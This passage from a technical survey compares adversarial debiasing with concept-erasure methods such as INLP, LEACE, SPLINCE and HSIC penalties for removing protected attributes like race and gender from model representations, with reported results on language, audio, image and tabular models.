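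The same study does not conclude that transformers are more biased than convolutional networks, an older type of image model. Its transformers were also slightly less accurate, which made the comparison unfair.

Attaching an adversary to every layer avoids having to choose one. Yin, Wang and Ling (2025) did this in *MABR* with two language models, BERT and RoBERTa. They had no labels for the protected attribute, so their adversaries predicted whether an example was likely to involve a biased shortcut. They counted an example as biased if the model got it wrong, or if a helper classifier that didn't know the true label could tell that the model would get it right.

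The table gives the gap in true positive rates between racial groups when the models predicted the sentiment of tweets, in percentage points.

| Adversaries | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 26.1 |
| All layers | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| All except layers 1–5 | 14.0 | 15.2 |
| All except layers 6–9 | 14.2 | 14.8 |
| All except layers 10–12 | 14.2 | 15.8 |

With adversaries on every layer, the gap fell by about half in both BERT and RoBERTa, while accuracy fell by 0.5 points for BERT and 1.6 for RoBERTa. The paper lists one set of learning rates for both models, so these results are evidence that settings can transfer.

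The individual layers mattered more in RoBERTa. Leaving some out widened its gap by 2.2 to 3.2 points, compared with at most 0.5 for BERT. The two models have nearly the same design and differ mainly in their pretraining, so even a shared architecture doesn't guarantee the same response. (The paper's description of the set-up names DeBERTa as the second model, but its results name RoBERTa.)

Results also depended on the task. When BERT predicted occupations from biographies, the gap between men and women was 13.5 points without debiasing and 10.1 with the full method. Without the multi-layer component, the gap was 12.8, so most of the benefit disappeared. Yin and colleagues averaged five runs but don't report how much the runs varied, so differences of less than a point may be due to chance.

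The best adversary can depend on the protected attribute, even when the predictor and the text stay the same. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, training against the largest adversary hid gender better than training against the original one, but hid age worse.

### Decision trees

A decision tree sorts people with a series of questions, such as "Is this person over 40?", and gives everyone who ends up in the same group the same score. Moving a cut-off such as 40 by a tiny amount usually changes nobody's score, so the cut-offs have no useful gradient and the 2018 rule can't adjust them. This is a serious limitation, because collections of trees are often the most accurate models for tabular data.

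Grari, Ruf and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Adversarial Gradient Tree Boosting*, found a way around it for gradient boosting. This technique builds trees one after another and adds up their outputs. Each new tree learns how the current scores should change. If $F_i$ is person i's current score, the ordinary target for the next tree is

$$r_i = -\frac{\partial L_P}{\partial F_i}.$$

This gradient is taken with respect to the score, so the cut-offs don't need one. A neural adversary that reads the scores can supply a matching quantity, $t_i = -\partial L_A/\partial F_i$. The next tree is then fitted to

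$$u_i = r_i - \lambda t_i.$$

This is gradient reversal applied to scores, without the 2018 projection term.

For example, suppose a man and a woman are both high earners, and the current model gives each a probability of 0.8. The ordinary target is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 for both, so the next tree should raise both scores a little. Suppose also that the adversary has learned to associate high scores with men, and sets the log-odds of "man" at 4p − 2, where p is the model's probability. It gives both people a 77% chance of being a man. The adversary's term t is 0.15 for the man and −0.49 for the woman, so with λ = 1 the new targets are 0.05 for him and 0.69 for her. The next tree is fitted to raise her score much more than his, but it can do so only if some input, such as sex or a proxy for it, distinguishes them.

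Boosting doesn't revise the trees it has already built, so bias in the early trees is hard to correct. Grari and colleagues found that the predictor sometimes outpaced the adversary from the start. They fixed this by first training the adversary on the predictions of an ordinary boosted model, then training it for several steps for each new tree.

They compared the methods on four datasets, after tuning each method so that the group with fewer positive predictions received them about 90% as often as the other group. Two of the datasets are Default, which covers Taiwanese credit card users, and Bank, which covers customers of a Portuguese bank. The table gives accuracy, averaged over ten random splits.

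| Model | Adult | COMPAS | Default | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, no debiasing | 86.8% | 69.1% | 82.9% | 90.8% |
| Boosted trees, neural adversary | 84.9% | 64.5% | 82.2% | 90.2% |
| Boosted trees, logistic adversary | 84.4% | 61.8% | 81.5% | 90.1% |
| Neural network, no debiasing | 85.3% | 67.5% | 82.1% | 90.3% |
| 2018 method | 83.3% | 64.1% | 81.4% | 90.0% |

The debiased trees were more accurate than the 2018 method on all four datasets, largely because trees were more accurate to begin with. On Adult, the trees were 1.5 points more accurate than the neural network before debiasing and 1.6 points more accurate than the 2018 method afterwards. Debiasing reduced accuracy by about the same amount for trees and networks on three datasets. On COMPAS, it reduced accuracy by 4.6 points for the trees and 3.4 for the networks.

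The results also bear on Zhang and colleagues' question about simple adversaries. Both adversaries read only the predictor's score, but the logistic one gave lower accuracy than the neural one on every dataset. When the target was equality of odds, it left a 12-point gap in false negative rates on COMPAS, compared with 2 points for the neural adversary. Training may explain part of the difference, because the neural adversary had more steps and a head start. Still, the logistic adversary did worse even though the label and the protected attribute each had only two values.

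Grari and colleagues found no benefit from the projection term for demographic parity. Wadsworth and colleagues' plain subtraction did about as well as the 2018 rule, but this finding conflicts with Celis and Keswani's results on altered versions of the Adult dataset.

The solution for gradient-boosted trees doesn't extend to random forests. A random forest grows its trees independently instead of using each one to correct the scores so far, so there is no step where the adversary's gradient could be used.

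### Pretrained models

Most developers now adapt, or fine-tune, a pretrained model for their task. Such a model may already represent the protected attribute well. Elazar and Goldberg tested DeepMoji, an encoder trained on 1.2 billion tweets to predict emojis. Attackers could infer race from its vectors with 84.7% accuracy, slightly better than the 83.9% for a network trained specifically to predict race.

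Debiasing can still start from a trained network. *Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (2020) describes several techniques for this, including adversarial fine-tuning. In tests on three tabular datasets and one image dataset, these techniques beat methods that only adjust a model's outputs.

Updating every weight in a large language model takes a lot of memory, so many developers use LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a trainable correction made from two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a correction of rank 16 has about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million fixed ones. Training only this correction also limits how much the adversary can change.

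In *Vectors Are Not Neutral*, Liu and colleagues used LoRA and gradient reversal to hide patients' recorded race in Llama-3.1-8B while it learned to summarise hospital records. They repeated the experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B, a model of similar size. For each model, they tried several adversary weights and chose the version with the best summaries among those with little leakage on validation data. The table shows how each model performed on test data with its own chosen weight and with the other model's. ROUGE-L measures overlap with the clinicians' wording. Guessing would identify race correctly 20% of the time.

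| Model | Adversary weight | Training steps | Attacker's accuracy | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.02 (selected) | 1,200 | 20.3% | 14.54 |
| Llama | 0.20 | 600 | 20.3% | 12.25 |
| Qwen | 0.20 (selected) | 1,000 | 20.0% | 13.98 |
| Qwen | 0.02 | 1,800 | 21.2% | 13.94 |

The weights selected for Llama and Qwen differ by a factor of ten, but they transfer better than that gap suggests. After longer training, Llama's weight worked almost as well on Qwen as Qwen's own. Qwen's weight was clearly worse on Llama, where it hid race equally well but produced poorer summaries.

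The stopping point also mattered. With a weight of 0.02, Qwen's ROUGE-L fell from 13.94 to 12.44 in the last 200 steps. Copying both the weight and the number of steps from another model could therefore give a poor result.

On a second dataset, a weight of 0.02 was again best for hiding race. The attacker identified race correctly 20.0% of the time, and ROUGE-L was 10.57, compared with 10.92 without the adversary's influence. This further suggests that settings can transfer, though both datasets come from the same collection of hospital records.

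Recorded gender was much harder to hide. Liu and colleagues used a larger adversary for it, but an attacker could still predict gender from the targeted vector with 70.0% accuracy, down from 76.9%, where chance was 50%.

### Models that write text

A language model generates text one word (or part of a word) at a time. These choices are discrete, so an adversary that took the finished text as input could not pass a gradient back to the model, just as it could not through a yes-or-no decision. Researchers therefore feed the adversary a vector from inside the model.

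Removing the protected attribute from the vector that the adversary reads removes it from the output only if all the information used to produce the output passes through that vector. This was true of Elazar and Goldberg's model, because their classifier received a single vector for each tweet. A transformer that writes text can also use the vectors for all the earlier words, so the attribute can reach the output without passing through the vector that the adversary reads.

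This helps explain why Liu and colleagues could hide race in the vector for the last word of the prompt but not in the summary. They also tried attaching a larger adversary to the average of all the words' vectors. Even in the version with the least leakage, an attacker guessed race correctly 30.8% of the time. They suspect that LoRA's small corrections can't easily remove clues that are spread across many words.

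Stronger debiasing made the summaries seem to reveal less about race, but it also made them much worse. After 2,000 steps with a weight of 0.10, an attacker built on a language model correctly predicted race from the summaries only 20.7% of the time, down from 29.9% for the selected version. But the overlap in medical concepts with the clinicians' summaries fell from 0.163 to 0.036. A simpler attacker, which used the frequency of words and word pairs, was still right 27.8% of the time.

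Al Ali, Libovický and Lauscher (2026), in *Bias Mitigation in Audio-Enabled LLMs through Adversarial Training and Distillation Methods*, tested the same procedure on three language models that accept speech, aiming to stop them from inferring a speaker's gender. Each model has an encoder that turns a recording into a sequence of vectors. The adversary received the average of these vectors, and training changed only the encoder.

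The researchers tried 48 combinations of settings on each model and saved four versions of each. They kept the versions that identified the speaker's gender with less than 60% accuracy, then chose the one that did best on a general audio benchmark. In the table, a refusal to answer counts as an error.

| | Qwen2-Audio | Qwen3-Omni | Nemotron-3-Nano-Omni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary weight | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.2 |
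| Learning rate | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Training steps | 500 | 125 | 375 |
| Gender accuracy, before | 81.5% | 99.9% | 96.4% |
| Gender accuracy, after | 46.0% | 54.5% | 50.8% |
| Refusals, after | 28.8% | 0% | 37.1% |
| Accuracy when it answered, after | 64.5% | 54.5% | 80.8% |
| Audio benchmark, before | 42.1% | 75.0% | 75.3% |
| Audio benchmark, after | 46.6% | 71.3% | 73.5% |

All three models met the target, but in different ways. Qwen3-Omni answered "female" for 95.5% of the recordings. Nemotron often refused to answer, but it could still detect gender. It was usually right when it did answer, and it used the correct pronoun 72% of the time when asked to describe a speaker's voice. Qwen3-Omni was the hardest to train. Only two of its saved versions fell below 60% accuracy at identifying gender and still scored close to the original model on the audio benchmark.

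Some of the information may remain because the adversary sees only the average of the encoder's vectors. Suppose the encoder produced 1 then −1 for every man and −1 then 1 for every woman. The average would be 0 for everyone, so the adversary could learn nothing from it. But the language model receives both numbers in order and could identify the speaker's gender perfectly.

The procedure did reduce stereotyping in every model. Al Ali and colleagues asked the models which of two words, such as "collaborative" and "independent", better described a speaker. They compared the odds of choosing the stereotypically masculine word for men and for women as a ratio, where 1 means no difference. The ratio fell from about 1.5 to 1.1 for Qwen2-Audio, from 1.3 to 1.1 for Qwen3-Omni and from 1.3 to 1.2 for Nemotron.

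This is good evidence that the procedure can work on different models after a new search for settings, but weaker evidence that the encoders no longer contain gender information. That is because Al Ali and colleagues measured gender detection by prompting the models and did not train a new attacker on the encoders' vectors.

### Models behind an interface

Many companies offer their models only through an interface that returns text or vectors. A customer can still test for leakage by training an attacker on this output. But the customer cannot compute the model's gradients or change its weights, and so cannot apply adversarial debiasing to the model itself.

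If the interface returns vectors, the customer can train a predictor on them with an adversary. Tong and colleagues did essentially this with CLIP, and the 2018 word-embedding experiment also used a learned transform on fixed vectors. This can debias the customer's predictor, but the original vectors still contain as much information about the protected attribute as before.

If the interface returns only text, the customer can change the input. Liu and colleagues tested an instruction to stay neutral about demographics on Llama without fine-tuning. An attacker could predict race from the summaries 30.6% of the time both with and without the instruction. The instruction also led the model to use general terms such as "race" or "ethnicity" in 46% of its summaries, up from less than 0.1% without it.

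For speech, the customer could alter the recordings. Al Ali and colleagues shifted every voice to the same pitch, which lowered Qwen3-Omni's gender accuracy from 99.9% to 66.2% and its score on the audio benchmark from 75.0% to 69.3%. Pitch shifting hid gender less effectively than adversarial training and harmed the model more.

### What the software toolkits accept

The two main toolkits support far fewer models than the 2018 paper's claim suggests. AIF360's *AdversarialDebiasing* builds its own classifier in TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, and doesn't accept a user's model. The user can choose the number of hidden units (200 by default), the adversary's weight (0.1) and the length of training, but a team that wants to debias an existing model would have to rewrite AIF360's code. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of fairness methods, includes a code outline with both the classifier and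 the adversary built in.

Fairlearn is more flexible because it accepts neural networks written in PyTorch or TensorFlow and supports both classification and regression. Its input must be a table of numbers, so users must first convert text and images. In both toolkits the adversary takes the predictor's output as input, and neither offers a hidden-layer adversary.

Fairlearn's guide warns that adversarial training is inherently difficult. It recommends a low learning rate, frequent checks on validation data and, for some tables, networks with a single hidden layer. The guide also recommends that the predictor output raw scores, but the predictor in its second example outputs probabilities.

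The guide's two examples show how much tuning matters. Both use the Adult dataset, with demographic parity between men and women as the goal. The table shows the share of people predicted to be high earners, calculated from the guide's figures for low earners.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Actual high earners | 11% | 31% |
| Predicted, basic settings | 2% | 52% |
| Predicted, after tuning | 26% | 13% |

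With the basic settings, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to be high earners was 49 points, more than twice the gap in the data. The tuned version used a larger network, a growing adversary weight and a shrinking learning rate. It reduced the gap to 13 points but reversed its direction, predicting twice as many women as men to be high earners. Its accuracy was 80%, only about four points better than predicting "low earner" for everyone.

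## Can the attribute be removed without an adversary?

A protected attribute can largely be removed without an adversary. Concept erasure edits the vectors a trained model produces and leaves the model unchanged, so the same procedure works with any architecture. LEACE, a widely used method, computes the edit with a formula instead of training two networks against each other, which avoids unstable training. On the data used to fit LEACE, no linear classifier can recover the attribute from the edited vectors. Neural networks often still can, and the methods that prevent this require training.

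Fitting an eraser also requires labels for the protected attribute, unless a substitute such as Shao and colleagues' profile text is available.

### Repeated projection

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, proposed iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which works as follows for two groups:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict Z from the vectors.
2. Remove from every vector its component along the direction that the classifier uses. The classifier now gives everyone the same score.
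3. Train a new classifier on the changed vectors and repeat until no linear classifier does better than guessing.

A classifier's nullspace is the set of vectors that it scores as zero, and step 2 moves every vector into it. To debias a whole network, one trains it normally, applies INLP to its last hidden layer and then retrains only the final linear layer. INLP needs no main task, so it can also be used on pretrained word embeddings.

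On GloVe word vectors, 35 rounds of INLP reduced a linear classifier's accuracy at detecting gender association from 100% to 49.3%. But a neural network with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

INLP can also remove much more than necessary. In a test on grammatical categories such as noun and verb, 20 rounds removed 360 dimensions from the vectors of the language model BERT, and a classifier could still predict the category better than by guessing. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions.

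### Why equal averages are enough

Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, replaced INLP's many rounds with a single round that removes the direction in which the two groups' average vectors differ. This hid the attribute from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed words' nearest neighbours less, though INLP did better on one standard test of bias.

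Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved why this works. A representation X has linear guardedness if no linear predictor can use it to guess Z with a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy. They showed that this holds exactly when every group has the same average vector:

$$E[X \mid Z=z] = E[X] \quad \text{for every } z.$$

One half of the proof generalises the earlier argument that a logistic adversary can't beat a constant guess when both groups have the same average. The other half shows that if the averages differ, a predictor that leans slightly in the direction of the difference has a lower cross-entropy than a constant guess. The averages are equal exactly when the covariance between X and Z is zero, which is the condition derived earlier for the word-embedding experiment.

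Many different edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance. Let μ be the overall average, Σ the covariance matrix of X and d the difference between two groups' averages. For two groups, the formula simplifies to

$$r(x) = x - \frac{d^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{d^\top \Sigma^{-1} d}\; d.$$

The fraction is a rescaled version of the score that the best least-squares classifier for Z would give x. This score determines how far each vector moves, and the movement is always along d. For any number of groups,

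$$r(x) = x - \Sigma^{1/2}\,\Pi\,\Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu),$$

where Π projects onto the directions in which the group averages differ after multiplication by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$.

Belrose and colleagues illustrate the formula with four data points. The first number in each vector is unrelated to Z, and the second number equals the first plus Z.

| Z | Original vector | INLP, one round | Second number set to 0 | LEACE |
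|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| −1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| 1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The group averages are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so d = (0, 2). The best linear classifier subtracts the first number from the second, which gives Z exactly. INLP therefore removes the direction (−1, 1), but the group averages still differ afterwards, at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). A linear attacker can still classify three of the four points correctly. A second round of INLP would remove everything left in the data.

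Setting the second number to zero equalises the averages, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the second number with the best estimate of it from the first, which reduces the mean squared change to 1.

### What LEACE achieves and where it fails

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on BERT's vectors for short biographies, with gender as the protected attribute. They compared it with the projection that Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues had trained against a linear adversary in 2022. The adversarial projection came close to hiding gender from logistic regression. LEACE hid it completely and was about 100 times faster. There is therefore little reason to use an adversary if the attacker is linear and the vectors are fixed.

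The effect on fairness depended on whether the classifier was retrained after erasure. Without retraining, its accuracy at predicting people's professions fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap in true positive rates between men and women fell from 19.8 to 8.4 percentage points. When Belrose and colleagues retrained it on the erased vectors, accuracy was 78.1%, but the gap rose to 15.8 points. Linear guardedness makes the average score of all men equal to that of all women, but it does not require this within each profession, so the retrained classifier could still treat men and women in the same profession differently.

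The guarantee also covers only linear attackers, so LEACE would not change the earlier example of two groups with the same average but different spreads. And it holds only for the data used to fit the eraser, because averages estimated from a sample differ slightly from those of new people. He and colleagues calculate that the squared error grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples.

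LEACE can also be applied to every layer, which avoids having to choose one. Belrose and colleagues did this with several language models, working from the first layer to the last because each edit changes the next layer's input. They removed grammatical categories rather than a protected attribute. The prediction loss of Meta's LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. Erasing information that a model relies on throughout can therefore do a lot of damage, even when the edits are small.

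### Preserving the link to the task

If most of the professors in a dataset are men, removing gender may also remove information about who is a professor. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) addresses this with SPLINCE. Like LEACE, SPLINCE sets the covariance between the vectors and Z to zero, but it also leaves their covariance with the task label Y unchanged. Doing both is possible only if the two covariances point in different directions.

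The extra condition often makes no difference. Holstege and colleagues prove that if two projections delete the same directions, a linear model retrained without regularisation (a penalty on large weights) makes the same predictions with either one. In the four-point example, setting the second number to zero gives (x₁, 0) and LEACE gives (x₁, x₁), and a linear model can extract the same information from either.

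SPLINCE can help if the final layer stays fixed or if its retraining includes regularisation. Holstege and colleagues tested the first case on language models that had to continue sentences such as "the plumber wanted that" with *he* or *she*. Each profession had one score for how male it is by stereotype and another for how male it is by definition, as with *waiter* and *waitress*. The table shows the factor by which a one-unit rise in each score multiplies the odds of *he*. A factor of 1 means no effect.

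| Model | Stereotype: original | LEACE | SPLINCE | Definition: original | LEACE | SPLINCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3.6 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 15.7 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 3.8 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 20.2 | 16.3 | 33.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 4.0 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 19.0 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

Both methods nearly eliminated the effect of stereotypes, and SPLINCE kept a stronger link to the definitions. However, compared with the original models, SPLINCE made this link much stronger in the two Llama 2 models and weaker in Llama 3, so preserving a covariance does not preserve a model's behaviour. SPLINCE can also distort the vectors more than LEACE does, and it sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

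### Erasing within each label

LEACE equalises the groups' averages over everyone. If the goal is closer to equality of odds, the averages should instead be equal among people with the same label. He and colleagues proved a linear version of the conflict that Matsui Smola and Smola describe. If the base rates differ and a linear predictor can still use a representation for the task, the groups' averages can't be equal both over everyone and among people with the same label.

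The proof is short. Let s be any linear score, and suppose that its average depends only on the label, with the value $a_1$ for people with Y = 1 and $a_0$ for people with Y = 0. If the groups' base rates are $p_0$ and $p_1$, their average scores differ by

$$(p_1 - p_0)(a_1 - a_0).$$

LEACE makes this difference zero. If the base rates differ, then $a_1 = a_0$, so on average the score no longer separates the two labels.

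In the earlier invented lender example, 60% of group A and 20% of group B would repay. A representation that is 1 for repayers and 0 for defaulters reveals nothing about the group that the label doesn't, but its group averages are 0.6 and 0.2. Subtracting 0.4 from everyone in group A makes the averages equal. Repayers then have the value 0.6 in group A and 1 in group B, so the edited representation reveals the group even among people with the same label.

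Task-conditional LEACE, an alternative from He and colleagues, finds the difference between the groups' averages separately for each label and removes both differences in one edit. It requires the task label and the protected attribute for fitting, but not for editing new vectors. INLP has a similar variant, in which each round's classifier trains only on people who share one label.

The main test used 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. In this dataset, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without one. The vectors came from RAD-DINO, a model pretrained on X-rays. All values in the table are AUCs.

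| | No erasure | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, logistic attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube among patients with the same diagnosis, better of two attackers | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The task-conditional version avoided about three-quarters of the performance loss that LEACE caused in the linear classifier, with almost the same leakage among patients with the same diagnosis. Much of that loss came from hiding information about the attribute that the diagnosis already reveals. Neither version stopped the stronger attacker. The logistic attacker also did better than chance against the task-conditional version, probably because only about 100 of the images used for fitting showed a tube without a collapsed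 lung.

He and colleagues also tested subtracting the overall average difference from the images with a tube, much as in the lender example. Among patients with the same diagnosis, this made the tube easier to detect than with no erasure. The neural network attacker's AUC rose by 0.07 to 0.14, depending on the model that produced the vectors.

A broader test used 85 pairs of labelled features in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. In each pair, one feature was the task and the other was the attribute to hide. After LEACE, a linear attacker had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and about 0.54 to 0.55 on new people. A neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90. Among people with the same task label, more than 90% of the original leakage remained, measured as the attacker's advantage over chance.

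The benefit of the task-conditional version was less clear here. It roughly halved the average loss that LEACE causes when a linear classifier ranks people from different groups, but this loss was already only 0.011 to 0.014. The improvement was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests, and it was concentrated in the third of pairs whose task and attribute were most strongly associated. In the third with the weakest association, the task-conditional version did slightly worse, so ordinary LEACE is sufficient there. He and colleagues can also estimate the loss from the original vectors before erasing anything, with an average error of about 0.003 on these pairs.

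### Measuring dependence directly

To stop nonlinear attackers, a method has to detect any difference between the groups' distributions. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures such differences without a second network. It requires a kernel, a function that measures how similar two representations are. For two groups of equal size, with a label similarity of 1 for people in the same group and 0 otherwise, the usual estimate reduces to

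$$\text{HSIC} = \tfrac14\,(\text{average similarity within groups} - \text{average similarity between groups}).$$

Suppose two men have the representations 0 and 2, and two women both have 1. If similarity is the product of two representations, the average similarity is 1 both within and between groups, so HSIC is zero. This kernel detects only differences between the groups' average representations. With the similarity $e^{-(a-b)^2}$, the average is about 0.75 within groups and 0.37 between them, so HSIC is about 0.10. With kernels like this one, HSIC is zero for the whole population only if the representation and Z are independent.

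Akbari and colleagues use HSIC in Obliviator, which edits finished vectors in several stages. In each stage, an encoder learns to make the vectors less dependent on Z while keeping them dependent on the original vectors and, if available, the task labels. A calculation then makes the remaining useful information easier for the next encoder to preserve.

Simai and colleagues use a simpler design. An encoder turns each vector into a code, and a decoder reconstructs the vector from the code and the person's protected attribute, Z. Because the decoder receives Z separately, the code can leave it out. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus λ times the HSIC between the code and Z.

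The table compares both methods on the biographies. It shows how accurately a new classifier could predict people's professions when the methods left gender about equally hard to recover.

| Source of vectors | Attacker's accuracy on gender | Profession, Simai and colleagues | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 70% | 56–65% |
| DeepSeek | about 57% | 76% | 50–70% |
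| Llama | about 63% | 81% | 66–74% |

Simai and colleagues describe 56% as roughly chance, so a little information about gender probably remained in the Llama vectors. Their method did not use the profession labels that the better version of Obliviator relied on. Its advantage was smaller on tweets, where race was the protected attribute. When the task was to predict whether a tweet mentioned another user, their method only matched the version of Obliviator that used task labels.

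These results are promising, but both methods still depend on training, and neither is guaranteed to work against every attacker. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no edit can stop all nonlinear attackers without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data was generated. In the worst case, a vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form.

Akbari and colleagues also compared Obliviator with Adversarial Scrubbing, which fine-tunes a whole language model against an adversary. A nonlinear attacker could still partly recover the protected attribute from the fine-tuned model. Obliviator kept higher task accuracy at the same level of erasure, even though it only edited vectors that a language model had already produced.

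HSIC can also replace the adversary while a predictor is training. One simply adds it to the task loss:

$$L = L_P + \lambda\,\text{HSIC}(R, Z),$$

where R is the prediction or a hidden representation. For equality of odds, one can calculate the penalty separately for each label. An adversary can fall behind when the predictor changes, but HSIC is recalculated from the current batch at every step. This is a good reason to expect steadier training, and in the earlier comparison on the Adult dataset, another dependence penalty (Cauchy–Schwarz) did give much steadier results than an adversary. The disadvantages are that someone has to choose the kernel, small batches give noisy estimates, and a batch of 1,000 people requires a table of a million similarities.

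### When an adversary is still the better choice

An adversary may be better if the organisation controls training and cares mainly about one predictor's decisions. An output adversary acts on those decisions directly, whereas the biography experiment shows that a classifier trained on erased vectors can still have a large gap. As in the earlier comparison with simple penalties, though, an adversary is worth the trouble mainly when Z or the decision is continuous or has many values, and no suitable kernel is obvious.

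Changing the network may also preserve more accuracy on the task. An eraser can only remove information from a finished vector, whereas adversarial training changes the layers that compute the vector, so the network may learn to use other evidence less closely tied to Z. Belrose and colleagues consider changes to training the most promising alternative if erasure at every layer proves unsatisfactory.

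Finally, anyone who has the original model can skip the eraser and read the unedited vectors. An organisation that publishes its model's weights therefore has to change those weights, using an adversary or a dependence penalty, and test the published model with new attackers.
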